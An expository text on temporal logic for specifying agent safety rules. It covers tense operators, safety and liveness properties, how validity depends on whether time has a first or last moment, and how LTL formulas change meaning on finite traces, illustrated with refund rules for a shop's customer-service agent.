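# Temporal rules for agent safety: past and future operators in finite episodes and open-ended deployments

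## Traces, tense operators and safety properties

Temporal logic is a logic for statements whose truth changes with time. It extends propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") with a few operators such as "it was once the case that" and "it will always be the case that". Philosophers developed it in the 1950s to study tense, free will and foreknowledge. Computer scientists later adopted it to state what a program must and must not do while it runs, and the same notation is now used for safety rules on software agents, such as a ban on payments before an approval. Such rules concern the order of events, which propositional logic alone cannot express.

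A trace is the ordered record of what an agent did and observed, one step after another. The running example is a customer-service agent, a language-model system that answers a shop's customers and can operate the shop's account and payment software. One of its traces has five steps:

login, lookup, approve, refund, logout

The agent signs in, looks up a customer's account, records an approval, pays a refund and signs out. The shop imposes four rules on it:

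- (A) No refund without an earlier approval.
- (B) A receipt eventually follows every refund.
- (C) At most three refunds per customer.
- (D) Lookups only while logged in.

The English wording of these rules is less exact than it looks. Rule A lets a single approval cover any number of later refunds, and rule B lets one receipt cover two earlier refunds. Rule C doesn't specify the period over which to count. Rule D depends on being logged in, which no single step of the trace records, so it has to be inferred from the latest login and whether a logout has followed.

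### Truth at a moment

In propositional logic "refund" is either true or false, but in temporal logic its truth can change from one moment to the next. On the trace above, it is true only at step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives the standard model, which consists of a set of moments, a relation that puts some moments before others, and an assignment that specifies the moments at which each basic statement is true. In a trace, the moments are the steps, arranged in a single line. Every formula is true or false at a particular step, which Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, describes as an implicit "now".

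The four oldest operators come from the philosopher Arthur Prior. With φ standing for any formula, their truth conditions at a moment are these:

- P φ is true if φ is true at some earlier moment.
- F φ is true if φ is true at some later moment.
- H φ is true if φ is true at all earlier moments.
- G φ is true if φ is true at all later moments.

Only P and F are needed, because H φ is equivalent to ¬P¬φ (φ failed at no earlier moment) and G φ is equivalent to ¬F¬φ. At step 3, where the approval happens, P login, F refund and H ¬refund are all true. The operators can also be nested. F P refund, "the agent will have paid a refund", is true at step 3 because the refund is in the past at step 5.

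All four definitions exclude the present. This strict reading is common in philosophy. Computer scientists mostly use the reflexive reading, which counts the present as part of both the past and the future. In this reading, O ("once") replaces P, while H, F and G keep their letters but now include the present, so H φ means "φ has held so far, including now". The formula H ¬refund illustrates the difference on the example trace.

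| Step | Event | H ¬refund, strict | H ¬refund, reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | login | true | true |
| 2 | lookup | true | true |
| 3 | approve | true | true |
| 4 | refund | true | false |
| 5 | logout | false | false |

The columns differ only at step 4. On the strict reading, the formula means that there was no refund before step 4, which is true. On the reflexive reading, it means that there has been no refund up to and including step 4, which is false because a refund occurs at that step.

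A difference in a single cell can change what a rule permits. Suppose the shop wants to allow at most one refund, and someone writes that refund → H ¬refund must hold at every step. Under the strict reading, this permits the first refund and forbids the second. Under the reflexive reading, it forbids all refunds, because any refund makes the right-hand side false at the step where it occurs. To express the intended rule under the reflexive reading, the writer has to exclude the current step by using Y, which means "at the previous step": refund → ¬Y O refund.

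Y belongs to a further group of operators that rely on time coming in separate steps or that link two formulas. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, state their reflexive truth conditions in a form that works for finite and infinite traces alike:

- X φ ("next") is true if a next step exists and φ is true there.
- Y φ ("yesterday") is true if a previous step exists and φ is true there.
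- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now up to, but not including, that one.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ is true now or at some earlier step, and φ is true at every step after that one, up to and including now.

At step 1 of the example, ¬logout U refund is true, because the refund comes at step 4 and no logout precedes it. At step 5 the same formula is false, because no refund comes at that step or later. The formula ¬refund S approve, "no refund since the approval", is true at step 3 and false from step 4 onward. The strict version of "since" leaves out the present here too and checks only the steps between the approval and the present, so the formula would still be true at step 4.

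The reflexive unary operators can be defined from the binary ones. F φ is short for true U φ, O φ is short for true S φ, and G and H are ¬F¬ and ¬O¬ as before. X also has a weak version, WX, which also holds when there is no next step. The formula ¬Y true, abbreviated "first", holds only at the first step, because Y requires a previous step. Similarly, ¬X true, abbreviated "last", holds only at the last step, so it never holds on an infinite trace.

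"Until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually, which rule writers often do not intend. For example, a rule might forbid deleting an account until the customer confirms. On the example trace nobody deletes anything, yet ¬delete U confirm is false at step 1 because nobody confirms. The weak until, W, removes this requirement. φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true or if φ holds from now on. Manna and Pnueli, in *Proving Precedence Properties*, call this operator "unless" and base on it their method for precedence properties, which require that one event not happen before another. Rule A is a precedence property.

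The reflexive reading loses no expressive power as long as X and Y are available. "At some strictly earlier moment φ" becomes Y O φ, and "at some strictly later moment φ" becomes X F φ. Without X, some expressive power would be lost. Under the strict reading, "next" can be defined as false U φ, because "false" can hold at every moment in between only if there are no such moments. This definition fails under the reflexive reading, where "until" already holds if φ is true now. Vardi notes that this is why the computer scientists' logic needs "next" as an operator of its own. Below, the letters O, H, F and G include the present, except where the discussion turns to first and last moments and uses the strict P, F, H and G.

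### Where the operators come from

Prior began work on a calculus of tenses around 1953. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior*, the final impulse was a footnote in which his former teacher John Findlay suggested that the conventions of tense were orderly enough to support a formal calculus. Prior was concerned with whether human freedom is compatible with divine foreknowledge. He presented the logic in lectures at Oxford and then in *Time and Modality* (1957).

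Hans Kamp added the operators "since" and "until" to temporal logic in his 1968 doctoral dissertation. He also proved that, over moments numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, temporal logic with the strict versions of these two operators can express exactly as much as first-order logic, which can state "for every moment" and "for some moment" directly. Vardi adds that operators on a single formula, like Prior's, are not enough to express all of this.

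Pnueli (1977) brought tense logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier work on program correctness had dealt mainly with programs that compute something and stop, and Pnueli wanted a logic that also covered concurrent programs and programs meant to run forever. He adapted an existing tense logic so that the future included the present, and he dropped the past operators because he found the future ones "convenient and adequate" for his purpose. The logic that grew out of this work, linear temporal logic (LTL), has "next" and "until" and, in its usual form, no past operators.

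Pnueli's choice gave up less than one might expect because past operators add no expressive power to linear temporal logics, which logicians had long known, according to Kupferman and Pnueli (1995) in *Once and For All*. Vardi's survey specifies that this holds when one judges a formula at the first step of the trace, as one normally does with a rule. Any rule that mentions the past then has an equivalent that mentions only the future. But expressive power is not all that matters in a notation, and past operators returned in 1985 with *The Glory of the Past* by Orna Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Lenore Zuck. Reynolds (2000), in *More Past Glories*, added to the case for past operators by showing that one can rewrite temporal formulas as simple combinations of past formulas, and that this normal form is a useful alternative to reasoning with automata. For someone writing rule A, past operators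 have a more immediate appeal because the English sentence already refers to something that happened earlier.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Some violations can be identified at a definite step, while others cannot. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized this distinction in two definitions that are still standard. The paper treats a property as the set of infinite traces that comply with it, and starts from the informal idea that a safety property rules out some bad event, while a liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens.

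A set of traces L is a safety property if every trace σ outside L has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside L for every infinite continuation β. Such a beginning is usually called a bad prefix, and no continuation can bring it back into compliance. Alpern and Schneider call the bad thing "irremediable". Rule A is a safety property, and login, lookup, refund is a bad prefix for it, since an approval at step 4 would come too late. Rules C and D are also safety properties. The bad prefixes for C contain a fourth refund to the same customer, and those for D contain a lookup before any login or after a logout with no new login in between.

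L is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some infinite continuation β with αβ in L. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives an equivalent test, which is that the set of finite beginnings of compliant traces must contain every finite trace. Rule B passes this test because a receipt at the next step would make up for any number of earlier refunds without one. Alpern and Schneider call properties of this form "leads-to" properties, and their example is a guarantee that every request for service is eventually answered.

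This difference determines what a monitor can report. A monitor is a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or undecided. Every violation of a safety property is settled at some finite step, so in principle a monitor can report it at that step. On an unending trace, a violation of rule B is never settled at a finite step, because even after the customer has waited a thousand steps, the receipt could still arrive at the next one.

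Many useful rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the shop requires that the agent eventually hand a disputed case to a human and pay no refund before then. A refund before the handover is a bad prefix, so the rule is not a liveness property. It is not a safety property either, because an agent that goes on forever with neither refund nor handover breaks the rule without producing a bad prefix. The rule has the same form as Alpern and Schneider's "until" example, and it is the conjunction of a safety property (no refund before the handover) and a liveness property (the handover eventually happens).

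They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea is short. The safety part contains all traces without a bad prefix, and the liveness part contains all traces that either comply or have a bad prefix. A trace that belongs to both has no bad prefix, so it must comply. The liveness part meets the definition of liveness because a finite beginning that is not a bad prefix has a compliant continuation, and if it is a bad prefix, all its continuations belong to the liveness part. A rule writer can therefore always split a mixed rule into a part whose violations a monitor could detect as they happen and a part whose violations it could not, though the parts may be less readable than the original.

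Whether a rule is a safety property in this sense does not depend on how much harm a violation does. A ban on greeting a customer twice is a safety property, while a requirement that the agent eventually report any fraud it detects is a liveness property, even though a shop would presumably care more about the fraud rule. Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property can never require that something eventually happen, and an agent that does nothing complies with A, C and D. It also complies with B, because it issues no refunds and so has no receipts to send.

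### Episodes, sessions and deployments

The definitions of safety and liveness above are for infinite traces, but the example trace has five steps. How the definitions apply to it depends on what the trace records. An episode is a run with a first step and a last step. A deployment is the whole history of an agent in use, with no planned last step. A session is a deployed agent's operation between two restarts, so it is an episode within a longer history.

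Pnueli drew a similar distinction between two types of program. Terminating programs should stop and present a result, and they are correct only if they are guaranteed to stop. Cyclic programs, such as operating systems, run to respond to outside events, and halting is abnormal for them. A cyclic program must typically respond to every request eventually, which is the form of rule B. A deployed agent resembles both types, because each of its sessions ends while the deployment continues.

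The same rule can therefore give different verdicts on the same events. If a customer receives three refunds on Monday and, after a restart, a fourth on Tuesday, each session complies with rule C but the deployment violates it. Under rule B, the verdict is uncertain even for the five-step trace, because the refund at step 4 has no receipt by step 5. This leaves an open obligation, which is something a rule requires later and that has not happened yet. No receipt will come if the five steps are a complete episode, but if they are a session, the agent may still send one after its next login. Alpern and Schneider made a finished run infinite by repeating its final state forever. In this example, the logout would repeat forever and the customer would never get a receipt.

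## Decide whether time has a first or last moment

The inferences a rule writer can draw also depend on whether the five example steps are a complete episode or part of a longer history. The apparent truism "What will always be, will be" is false at the last step of an episode. Yde Venema writes in the book chapter *Temporal Logic* that whether time is bounded is generally not the most interesting issue for a logician. It matters more to someone who writes rules for an agent, because the agent's record may have a first step, a last step, both, or neither.

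The strict operators P, F, H and G show the effect of a first or last moment most clearly because they exclude the present. On the reflexive reading, which includes the present, "p at every step so far" always implies "p at some step so far". On the strict reading, this implication fails at the first step because there are no earlier steps.

### Validity on a flow of time

A flow of time consists of moments and their order. It does not specify which basic statements are true at each moment. A formula is valid on a flow if it is true at every moment, no matter which basic statements are true when. Validity therefore depends on the shape of the timeline and not on what the agent does, so a rule writer can rely on a valid formula before seeing any trace. On the example trace, refund → P approve is true at all five steps, but it is not valid on a flow of five moments, because a different agent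 could pay the refund first and get the approval later.

Some formulas are valid on every flow, and the minimal tense logic Kt generates exactly these. It starts from the tautologies of propositional logic and adds four axioms, in which p and q stand for any statements:

- H(p → q) → (Hp → Hq)
- G(p → q) → (Gp → Gq)
- p → GPp
- p → HFp

Kt has three rules of inference. Modus ponens derives q from p and p → q. The two necessitation rules put H or G in front of any formula already proved. They apply only to theorems, so they do not justify inferring "the agent will always be logged in" from "the agent is logged in".

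The axioms that use only H or only G are familiar from other modal logics, but the two that combine past and future operators are specific to tense logic. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry translates p → GPp as "What is, will always have been" and p → HFp as "What is, has always been going to be".

To see why p → GPp holds on every flow, suppose p is true at a moment t, and let s be any later moment. Pp is true at s because p is true at t, which is earlier. Since s could be any later moment, GPp is true at t. If t has no later moments, GPp is still true at t, because there is no later moment at which Pp could be false. The argument assumes nothing about how the moments are arranged. Exchanging "earlier" and "later" throughout gives a proof of p → HFp, the mirror image of p → GPp. Exchanging P with F and H with G gives the mirror image of any formula.

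Substituting ¬p for p in the axiom p → HFp gives ¬p → HF¬p, and contraposition turns this into ¬HF¬p → p. Since ¬H is equivalent to P¬, and ¬F¬ to G, the result is PGp → p. For example, if it was true at some earlier step that the account would be locked at every later step, then the account is locked now. This holds on every timeline, whether or not it has a first or last moment.

### Transitivity and linearity

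Kt is the logic of all flows, including some that look nothing like a trace. Further axioms narrow the range of flows. A formula corresponds to a property of flows if it is valid on exactly the flows that have that property.

The formula Gp → GGp corresponds to transitivity, which means that if t is earlier than s and s is earlier than r, then t is earlier than r. On a transitive flow, if Gp is true at t, then p is true at every such r, so GGp is also true at t. On a flow that is not transitive, some moments t, s and r have t earlier than s and s earlier than r, but t not earlier than r. Let p be true at exactly the moments later than t. Then Gp is true at t, but p is false at r, so Gp is false at s and GGp is false at t.

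A rule writer could accidentally lose transitivity by reading "earlier" as "immediately before". In the trace "approve, lookup, refund", the formula P approve would then be false at the refund, and rule A would forbid the refund even though an approval came earlier. Venema includes transitivity in his definition of a flow, so his version of Kt has Gp → GGp as an axiom.

Two formulas together express linearity. PFp → (Pp ∨ p ∨ Fp) rules out branching towards the future, and its mirror image rules out branching towards the past. Suppose a tester restarts an agent twice from the same saved step, and only the first run contains a refund. The two runs form a tree that branches at the saved step. At any later step of the second run, PF refund is true because the first run has a refund after the saved step. But the second run has no refund before, at or after the current step, so the first formula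 fails. The mirror image fails when two agents' separate logs merge into one.

A single trace does not branch into the past or the future. Adding the transitivity and linearity axioms to Kt gives the logic of all strict linear orderings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Lt. No formula in these operators expresses that no moment is earlier than itself, and the linearity axioms cannot exclude two disconnected timelines. According to the encyclopedia, requiring that no moment precede itself and that there be only one timeline makes no further formula valid, so the inferences stay the same.

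### Four shapes of discrete time

An agent acts in separate steps, and only finitely many steps lie between any two. A linear timeline with this property has one of four shapes.

| Shape | Example | Order of the moments | Characteristic formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last moment | an episode | 1, 2, …, n | BEG, END |
| First moment only | a fully logged deployment | 0, 1, 2, … | BEG, NOEND |
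| Last moment only | a finished log whose start is lost | …, −2, −1, 0 | NOBEG, END |
| Neither | a running deployment whose early log is lost | …, −1, 0, 1, … | NOBEG, NOEND |

A log that has lost its start did have one, of course. Treating its past as endless is a way to avoid relying on a first step that nobody can inspect. The four names in the last column stand for these formulas:

- BEG: H false ∨ P H false
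- END: G false ∨ F G false
- NOBEG: P true
- NOEND: F true

The constant false holds at no moment, so H false is true only at the first moment, where there are no earlier moments, just as ¬Y true was. BEG therefore means that the present is the first moment or that some earlier moment was. NOBEG means that there is an earlier moment. If NOBEG is valid, it is true at every moment, so the past is endless. END and NOEND are the same conditions for the future, with "later" in place of "earlier" and "last" in place of "first".

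In their survey chapter on temporal logic, Hodkinson and Reynolds call the natural numbers, which have a first moment but no last one, the dominant model of linear time. A theorem from the literature may therefore not hold for an episode, which has a last moment, or for a log without a start.

The next table lists which inferences hold on each shape, assuming an episode has at least two steps. "Fails" means the formula is false at some moment for some choice of p, though it may be true in other cases.

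| Formula | First and last | First only | Last only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p → GPp | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| p → HFp | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Hp → Pp | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Gp → Fp | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| p → FPp | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| FGp → GFp | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| PHp → HPp | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| H(Hp → p) → Hp | holds | holds | fails | fails |
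| G(Gp → p) → Gp | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| (Fp ∧ G(p → Fp)) → GFp | holds | holds | holds | holds |

### Vacuous truth at the ends

Hp → Pp fails at a first moment. No moment is earlier, so Hp is vacuously true there whatever p is, and Pp is false. If every moment has an earlier one, Hp guarantees p at that earlier moment, which makes Pp true. Hp → Pp is therefore valid on exactly the flows without a first moment, and it expresses the same property as the formula P true.

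A rule that relies on a clean record is open to this problem. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay without supervision only if the agent has complied with its rules at every earlier step:

pay → H comply

At step 1 the agent has no record, so H comply is true and the rule lets it pay. If the shop wanted evidence of good conduct, it has to ask for some:

pay → (H comply ∧ P comply)

This version still accepts a record of one step. Requiring a longer record would need a count or nested uses of P. On a timeline without a first moment, the addition is redundant, so testing the rule only on such a timeline would show no difference between the two versions.

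The formula Gp → Fp, which Prior glossed as "What will always be, will be", fails in the same way at a last moment. At the logout step of the example, if the trace is a complete episode, G ¬refund is true and F ¬refund is false. This affects rules that require a later action. Rule B, written as refund → F receipt, is false whenever the agent pays a refund at the last step, since no receipt can follow. A rule that forbids a later action, such as close → G ¬refund, is true at the last step whatever the agent does there.

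The footnote by Findlay that prompted Prior's work contains a principle with the same weakness. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, "all events, past and future will be past". For a present event, a natural formalization is p → FPp, which requires a later moment from which the event is past, so an event at the last moment never becomes past. In the example, F P logout is false at every step, even at step 4, when the logout is about to happen. The axiom p → GPp still holds because G does not require a later moment to exist. At a last moment, "it will always have happened" is therefore true and "it will have happened" is false, although in English the first seems to imply the second.

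### Recurrence and permanence in a short episode

If the future is endless, GFp means that p will keep recurring, and FGp means that p will hold for good from some later moment on. Venema illustrates this on the natural numbers with q, which is true at every number above 1,000, and r, which is true at the even numbers. FGq is true at 0 because q holds at every number after 1,000. GFr is true at every number, but FGr is true at no number because there is always a later odd number.

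Both combinations lose their meaning in an episode. The next table gives the values of the combinations and their mirror images at each moment of a four-moment episode.

| Moment | GFp | FGp | HPp | PHp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | true |

None of these values depends on p. Moment 4 has no later moments, so Fp is false and Gp is vacuously true there. GFp is therefore false at moments 1, 2 and 3, which all come before moment 4, and vacuously true at moment 4 itself. FGp is true at moments 1, 2 and 3 because Gp is true at moment 4, and it is false at moment 4 because F needs a later moment. So GFp only tests whether a moment is the last one, and FGp only tests whether a later one exists. The two right-hand columns follow in the same way from moment 1, where Pp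 is false and Hp is vacuously true.

Suppose the shop requires the agent to keep sending status reports and writes this as GF report. Judged at the first step of a four-step episode, every agent violates the rule, even one that sends a report at every step. If the shop requires that the customer's data eventually stay encrypted and writes this as FG encrypted, every agent complies, even one that never encrypts anything. In an episode, the reflexive versions of GF p and FG p both mean that p is true at the last step.

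If a deployment has a first moment but no last one, GF and FG regain their meaning, but HP and PH do not. Whatever p is, HPp is still true only at moment 0, and PHp is still true at every moment after it. On the integers, which have no first or last moment, the truth of all four combinations depends on p. HPp, read as "it has happened again and again, however far back one looks", is therefore informative only when the past is endless.

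### Induction and well-ordering

A common way to prove that an agent never breaks a rule is by induction. One shows that the agent complies at the start and that it complies at any later step if it complied at every step before it. In tense logic, the inference is H(Hp → p) → Hp, where p means that the agent complies and Hp means that it complied at every earlier moment. The formula needs no separate clause for the start because Hp is vacuously true at the first moment, so Hp → p yields p. Hp is then true at the second moment, so p holds there too. Any moment before the present one is finitely many steps from the first, so the argument reaches it. The inference is therefore valid both for an episode and for a fully logged deployment.

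The argument needs a first moment to start from. If an agent has broken the rule at every moment of an endless past, then Hp is false at every moment, because there is always an earlier violation. Hp → p is therefore true at every moment, so the premise H(Hp → p) holds even though the conclusion Hp is false. A check that looks only for the first violation would find nothing, because every violation came after another one.

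The mirror image, G(Gp → p) → Gp, depends on whether time has a last moment. In an episode, Gp is vacuously true at the last moment. If that moment lies ahead, the premise yields p there, then p at the moment before it, and so on back to the moment after the present. The inference fails on the natural numbers. If p is false at every number, Gp is also false at every number, because every number has a later one. Gp → p is then true at every number, so the premise is true and the conclusion Gp is false. An engineer who shows that each step is safe provided that all later steps are safe has therefore shown that every step of an episode is safe, but the same argument doesn't establish safety for a deployment without a last step.

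The formula H(Hp → p) → Hp is valid on a linear timeline exactly when the timeline is well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty set of its moments has an earliest member. To see why it fails on other timelines, take a non-empty set with no earliest member and let p be false at exactly the moments in that set. At each of these moments, Hp is false because p is false at some earlier member, so Hp → p is true. At all other moments, Hp → p is true because p is true. The premise H(Hp → p) therefore holds everywhere, but Hp is false at each member of the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that no first-order sentence about "earlier than" can express well-ordering. A temporal formula can, because to be valid it must hold for every assignment of truth values to p, and each set of moments corresponds to one such assignment.

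Another kind of induction holds on all four shapes. (Fp ∧ G(p → Fp)) → GFp means that if p will happen, and each later occurrence is followed by another, then p will keep happening. In an episode it holds only because the two parts of the premise can't both be true. Suppose the shop requires every reminder to a customer to be followed by another. The agent can comply in an open-ended deployment by sending a reminder every week, but in an episode it can comply only by never sending one, because no reminder would follow the last. The formula is still valid, but once the agent sends a first reminder in an episode, it can't satisfy a rule that requires the premise.

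The formula can still fail on a discrete timeline with infinite gaps. The encyclopedia's example is a copy of the natural numbers followed by a copy of the integers, with p true throughout the first part and nowhere in the second. Seen from the first moment, each occurrence of p has a successor, but p does not recur forever, because there are moments after all of the occurrences. To exclude such timelines, one can use FIN-INT, which expresses that only finitely many moments lie between any two:

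(G(Gp → p) → (FGp → Gp)) ∧ (H(Hp → p) → (PHp → Hp))

Its first half repeats the backward argument for episodes, but starts from a later moment at which Gp is true instead of the last moment, and reaches the present in finitely many steps. If the timeline has a last moment, the assumption FGp is unnecessary. END guarantees that either G false or FG false holds. The first implies Gp and the second implies FGp, so G(Gp → p) → Gp follows in both cases.

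These formulas are enough to axiomatize the two endless timelines that matter most here. The encyclopedia gives two equivalent sets of axioms for each, in addition to those of Lt:

- The logic of the natural numbers, Nt, adds BEG, NOEND and FIN-INT. Alternatively, it adds NOEND, the recurrence formula (Fp ∧ G(p → Fp)) → GFp, and the well-ordering formula H(Hp → p) → Hp.
- The logic of the integers, Zt, adds NOBEG, NOEND and FIN-INT. Alternatively, it adds NOBEG, NOEND, the recurrence formula and its mirror image.

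Both are complete, meaning that they prove every formula valid on their timelines. The two FIN-INT versions differ only in BEG and NOBEG, so any difference that Prior's four operators can express between a fully logged deployment and one with an endless past comes from the existence of a first moment. Exchanging past and future in Nt gives the logic of a finished log with a lost start. For episodes, BEG, END and FIN-INT together single out the finite timelines among the linear ones.

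Nt and Zt are also decidable, so a program can determine whether a proposed inference holds on either timeline. For richer languages, Lichtenstein and Pnueli's *Propositional Temporal Logics* gives complete axioms and a decision procedure for linear, discrete time with past operators. It also marks the parts that aren't needed when a specification uses only future operators.

### Truth at every moment and truth at the first

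In all these results, "valid" means true at every moment, but a rule writer normally judges a rule only at the first step. For example, *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) uses linear temporal logic with past operators and defines a trace as satisfying a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position.

The two conventions lead to different notions of validity. *A Hierarchical Analysis of Propositional Temporal Logic Based on Intervals* calls a formula valid in the floating sense if it is true at every position of every trace, and valid in the anchored sense if it is true at the first position of every trace. The paper adopts the floating sense because it is more traditional. It credits the anchored sense to Manna and Pnueli, who argued that it was superior. The anchored sense is appealing for specification because it judges whether a run complies from its start,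 without requiring a separate verdict at each later step.

Anchoring makes it unsound to step from a proved formula p to Gp, the rule called necessitation. H false is valid in the anchored sense because it is true at the first moment of every trace that has one. But it is false at the second moment, which has an earlier moment, so G H false is false at the first moment of any trace with two or more moments. The corresponding step to Hp remains sound but is useless, since every formula that begins with H is true at a first moment. The axioms of Kt stay valid because they are true at every moment, including the first.

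On timelines with a first moment, one can translate between the two senses:

- p is valid in the floating sense if and only if p ∧ Gp is valid in the anchored sense.
- p is valid in the anchored sense if and only if H false → p is valid in the floating sense.

Proving p in the floating sense is therefore enough to prove Gp in the anchored sense, but a proof of p that assumes the current moment is the first is not.

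A first moment can make an inference rule unsound, even in the floating sense, if the rule adds an operator that requires an earlier moment. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) uses a "previous" operator that, like Y, is false at time 0 whatever formula it is applied to. Putting this operator in front of a proved formula would be unsound, so the proof rule has an extra premise ensuring that the current time is not the initial one. A weak operator can avoid the same problem at the last moment. *Logic Column 11*, which covers finite and infinite sequences, keeps the rule "from p infer next p" because its "next" is weak, so "next p" is true at the final state for every p.

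For a rule writer, the most immediate danger of the anchored convention is a rule that checks almost nothing. Rule A might appear in a specification as refund → P approve. Read as a claim about every step, this is correct. Judged only at the first step, it forbids a refund at step 1 and permits unapproved refunds at all later steps. With strict operators, the intended rule is

(refund → P approve) ∧ G(refund → P approve)

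and both halves are necessary, because strict G leaves out the first step.

Simplifying such a rule can also change its meaning. At the first moment, P approve is equivalent to "false", since nothing precedes it. Substituting "false" for P approve inside G(refund → P approve) gives G(refund → false), which bans every later refund, even an approved one. An equivalence that holds only at the first moment can be used to replace a whole rule, but not a part inside another operator. The same limit applies to future-only equivalents of past rules, which need to match the originals only at the first moment.

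## Move a rule between infinite and finite traces

Rule writers often take formulas from catalogues compiled for infinite traces and apply them to finite episodes, where their meaning may change. The reflexive reading avoids some of the failures described above, since G p implies F p even at the last step. But the last step still has no next step, which changes the meaning of several common rules.

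### LTLf and the missing next step

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) uses the name LTLf for LTL over finite traces. The two logics have the same formulas, and the truth conditions given earlier for X and U apply to both. An LTLf trace has a finite, nonzero number of steps, so φ U ψ requires ψ to hold by the last step. At the last step, X φ is false and WX φ is true, whatever φ is. X and WX are equivalent on infinite traces, so people who learned LTL on infinite traces never had to choose between them.

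In a finite episode, the order of a negation and a "next" matters. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to delete an account directly after an approval. On infinite traces, approve → X ¬delete and approve → ¬X delete are equivalent. If an episode ends with the approval, there is no next step, so X ¬delete is false and ¬X delete is true. The version with X ¬delete therefore also forbids the agent to stop right after an approval, which the shop did not intend. On both kinds of trace, a negation can move past a "next" if X and WX (weak next) are exchanged: ¬X p is equivalent to WX ¬p and, as Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018) note in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, ¬WX p is equivalent to X ¬p.

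The choice also affects programs that evaluate formulas. On infinite traces, G p is equivalent to p ∧ X G p, which reduces a claim about the whole future to one about the present and one about the next step. At the last step of an episode, X G p is false, so the right-hand side is false even if p is true. A program that uses this equation to work backwards from the last step therefore returns "false" for every episode. On finite traces, the correct unfolding is p ∧ WX G p. "Eventually" needs the strong operator, so F p unfolds as p ∨ X F p. With WX instead, every episode would satisfy F p, because WX F p is true at the last step whether or not p ever happens.

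### Five rules that change their meaning

| Rule in English | Formula | Infinite trace | Finite trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps sending reports | GF report | infinitely many reports | a report at the last step |
| The data eventually stay encrypted | FG encrypted | encrypted from some step on | encrypted at the last step |
| The agent always has a next step | G X true | always true | always false |
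| The agent eventually stops | F ¬X true | always false | always true |
| Every retry is followed by another retry | G(retry → X F retry) | no retries, or infinitely many | no retries |

The first two rows reflect the earlier result that GF p and FG p are equivalent in an episode. At the last step, F p and G p both mean p, so each formula holds exactly when p is true there. GF p requires p to occur at or after every step, including the last, and an occurrence at the last step satisfies this for all earlier steps. FG p requires p to hold from some step to the end, which always includes the last step, and the last step alone is enough. When a trace records one event per step, an episode that ends in a logout therefore violates GF report no matter how many reports the agent sent.

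Simplifying a formula for finite traces can lead to the same collapse. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) gives the example that every reviewer reaches a moment after which all the submissions they review will eventually be evaluated. On finite traces, this is equivalent to requiring that, at the last step, all submissions assigned to the reviewer are evaluated. This is a sensible deadline if "evaluated" is a lasting state of a submission, but if it is an event, the rule requires all evaluations to take place at the last step.

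De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting "always" and "eventually" is not meaningful in LTLf. Nesting them is still useful when a Boolean connective separates them, as in rule B, G(refund → F receipt).

Once the type of trace is fixed, whether the two rules about stopping hold doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every finished log satisfies F ¬X true, including the log of an agent that crashed, so a shop that wants the agent to finish its work can't rely on that formula. It would have to name an event that counts as finishing, as in F resolved.

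In an episode, the retry rule bans retries, just as the earlier rule banned reminders. Such a rule is probably meant to keep the agent trying until it succeeds. The formula G(retry → X F (retry ∨ success)) is closer to that, because a success must follow the last retry in an episode. In an endless deployment, however, an agent can satisfy this version by retrying forever. The formula G(retry → F success) requires a success in both settings.

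### Encoding an episode as an infinite trace

A general way to preserve the finite meaning is to turn the episode into an infinite trace and mark where it really ended. De Giacomo and Vardi do this with an extra proposition, which they call Tail and which is easier to remember as "alive". It is true at every step of the episode and false forever afterwards, as this formula states:

alive ∧ (alive U G ¬alive)

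The rule then has to be translated so that the added steps don't count. With φ′ as the translation of φ, the temporal operators change as follows, and everything else stays as it is:

- X φ becomes X(alive ∧ φ′).
- WX φ becomes X(¬alive ∨ φ′).
- φ U ψ becomes φ′ U (alive ∧ ψ′).
- F φ becomes F(alive ∧ φ′).
- G φ becomes G(alive → φ′).

For example, G logged_in becomes G(alive → logged_in), which no longer requires the agent to be logged in after the episode ends. The translation allows a tool built for LTL to be used on LTLf formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi use it to show that deciding whether some finite trace satisfies a formula is no harder, in the worst case, than deciding whether some infinite trace does.

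Many people skip the translation. The developers of Declare, a framework for describing business processes by constraints, left the constraints unchanged and added an invisible "end" activity that repeats forever. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) shows that this shortcut is wrong in general and works out when it is right.

Endless padding, in which "end" is true and every other proposition is false, turns an episode into an infinite trace. A formula is insensitive to infiniteness if it has the same truth value on every episode as on that episode's padded trace. An LTL tool can test a formula φ by checking whether φ and its translation φ′ agree on all padded traces.

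Rules A and B both pass. Rule A can be written as ¬refund W approve. The padding contains no refund or approval, so it can neither break the rule nor supply a missing approval. For rule B, the padding creates no new obligation because it contains no refund, and it discharges no old one because it contains no receipt. The example trace has a refund at step 4 and no receipt, so it violates rule B with or without padding. These results apply to complete traces. What a monitor should report before a trace is complete is a separate question.

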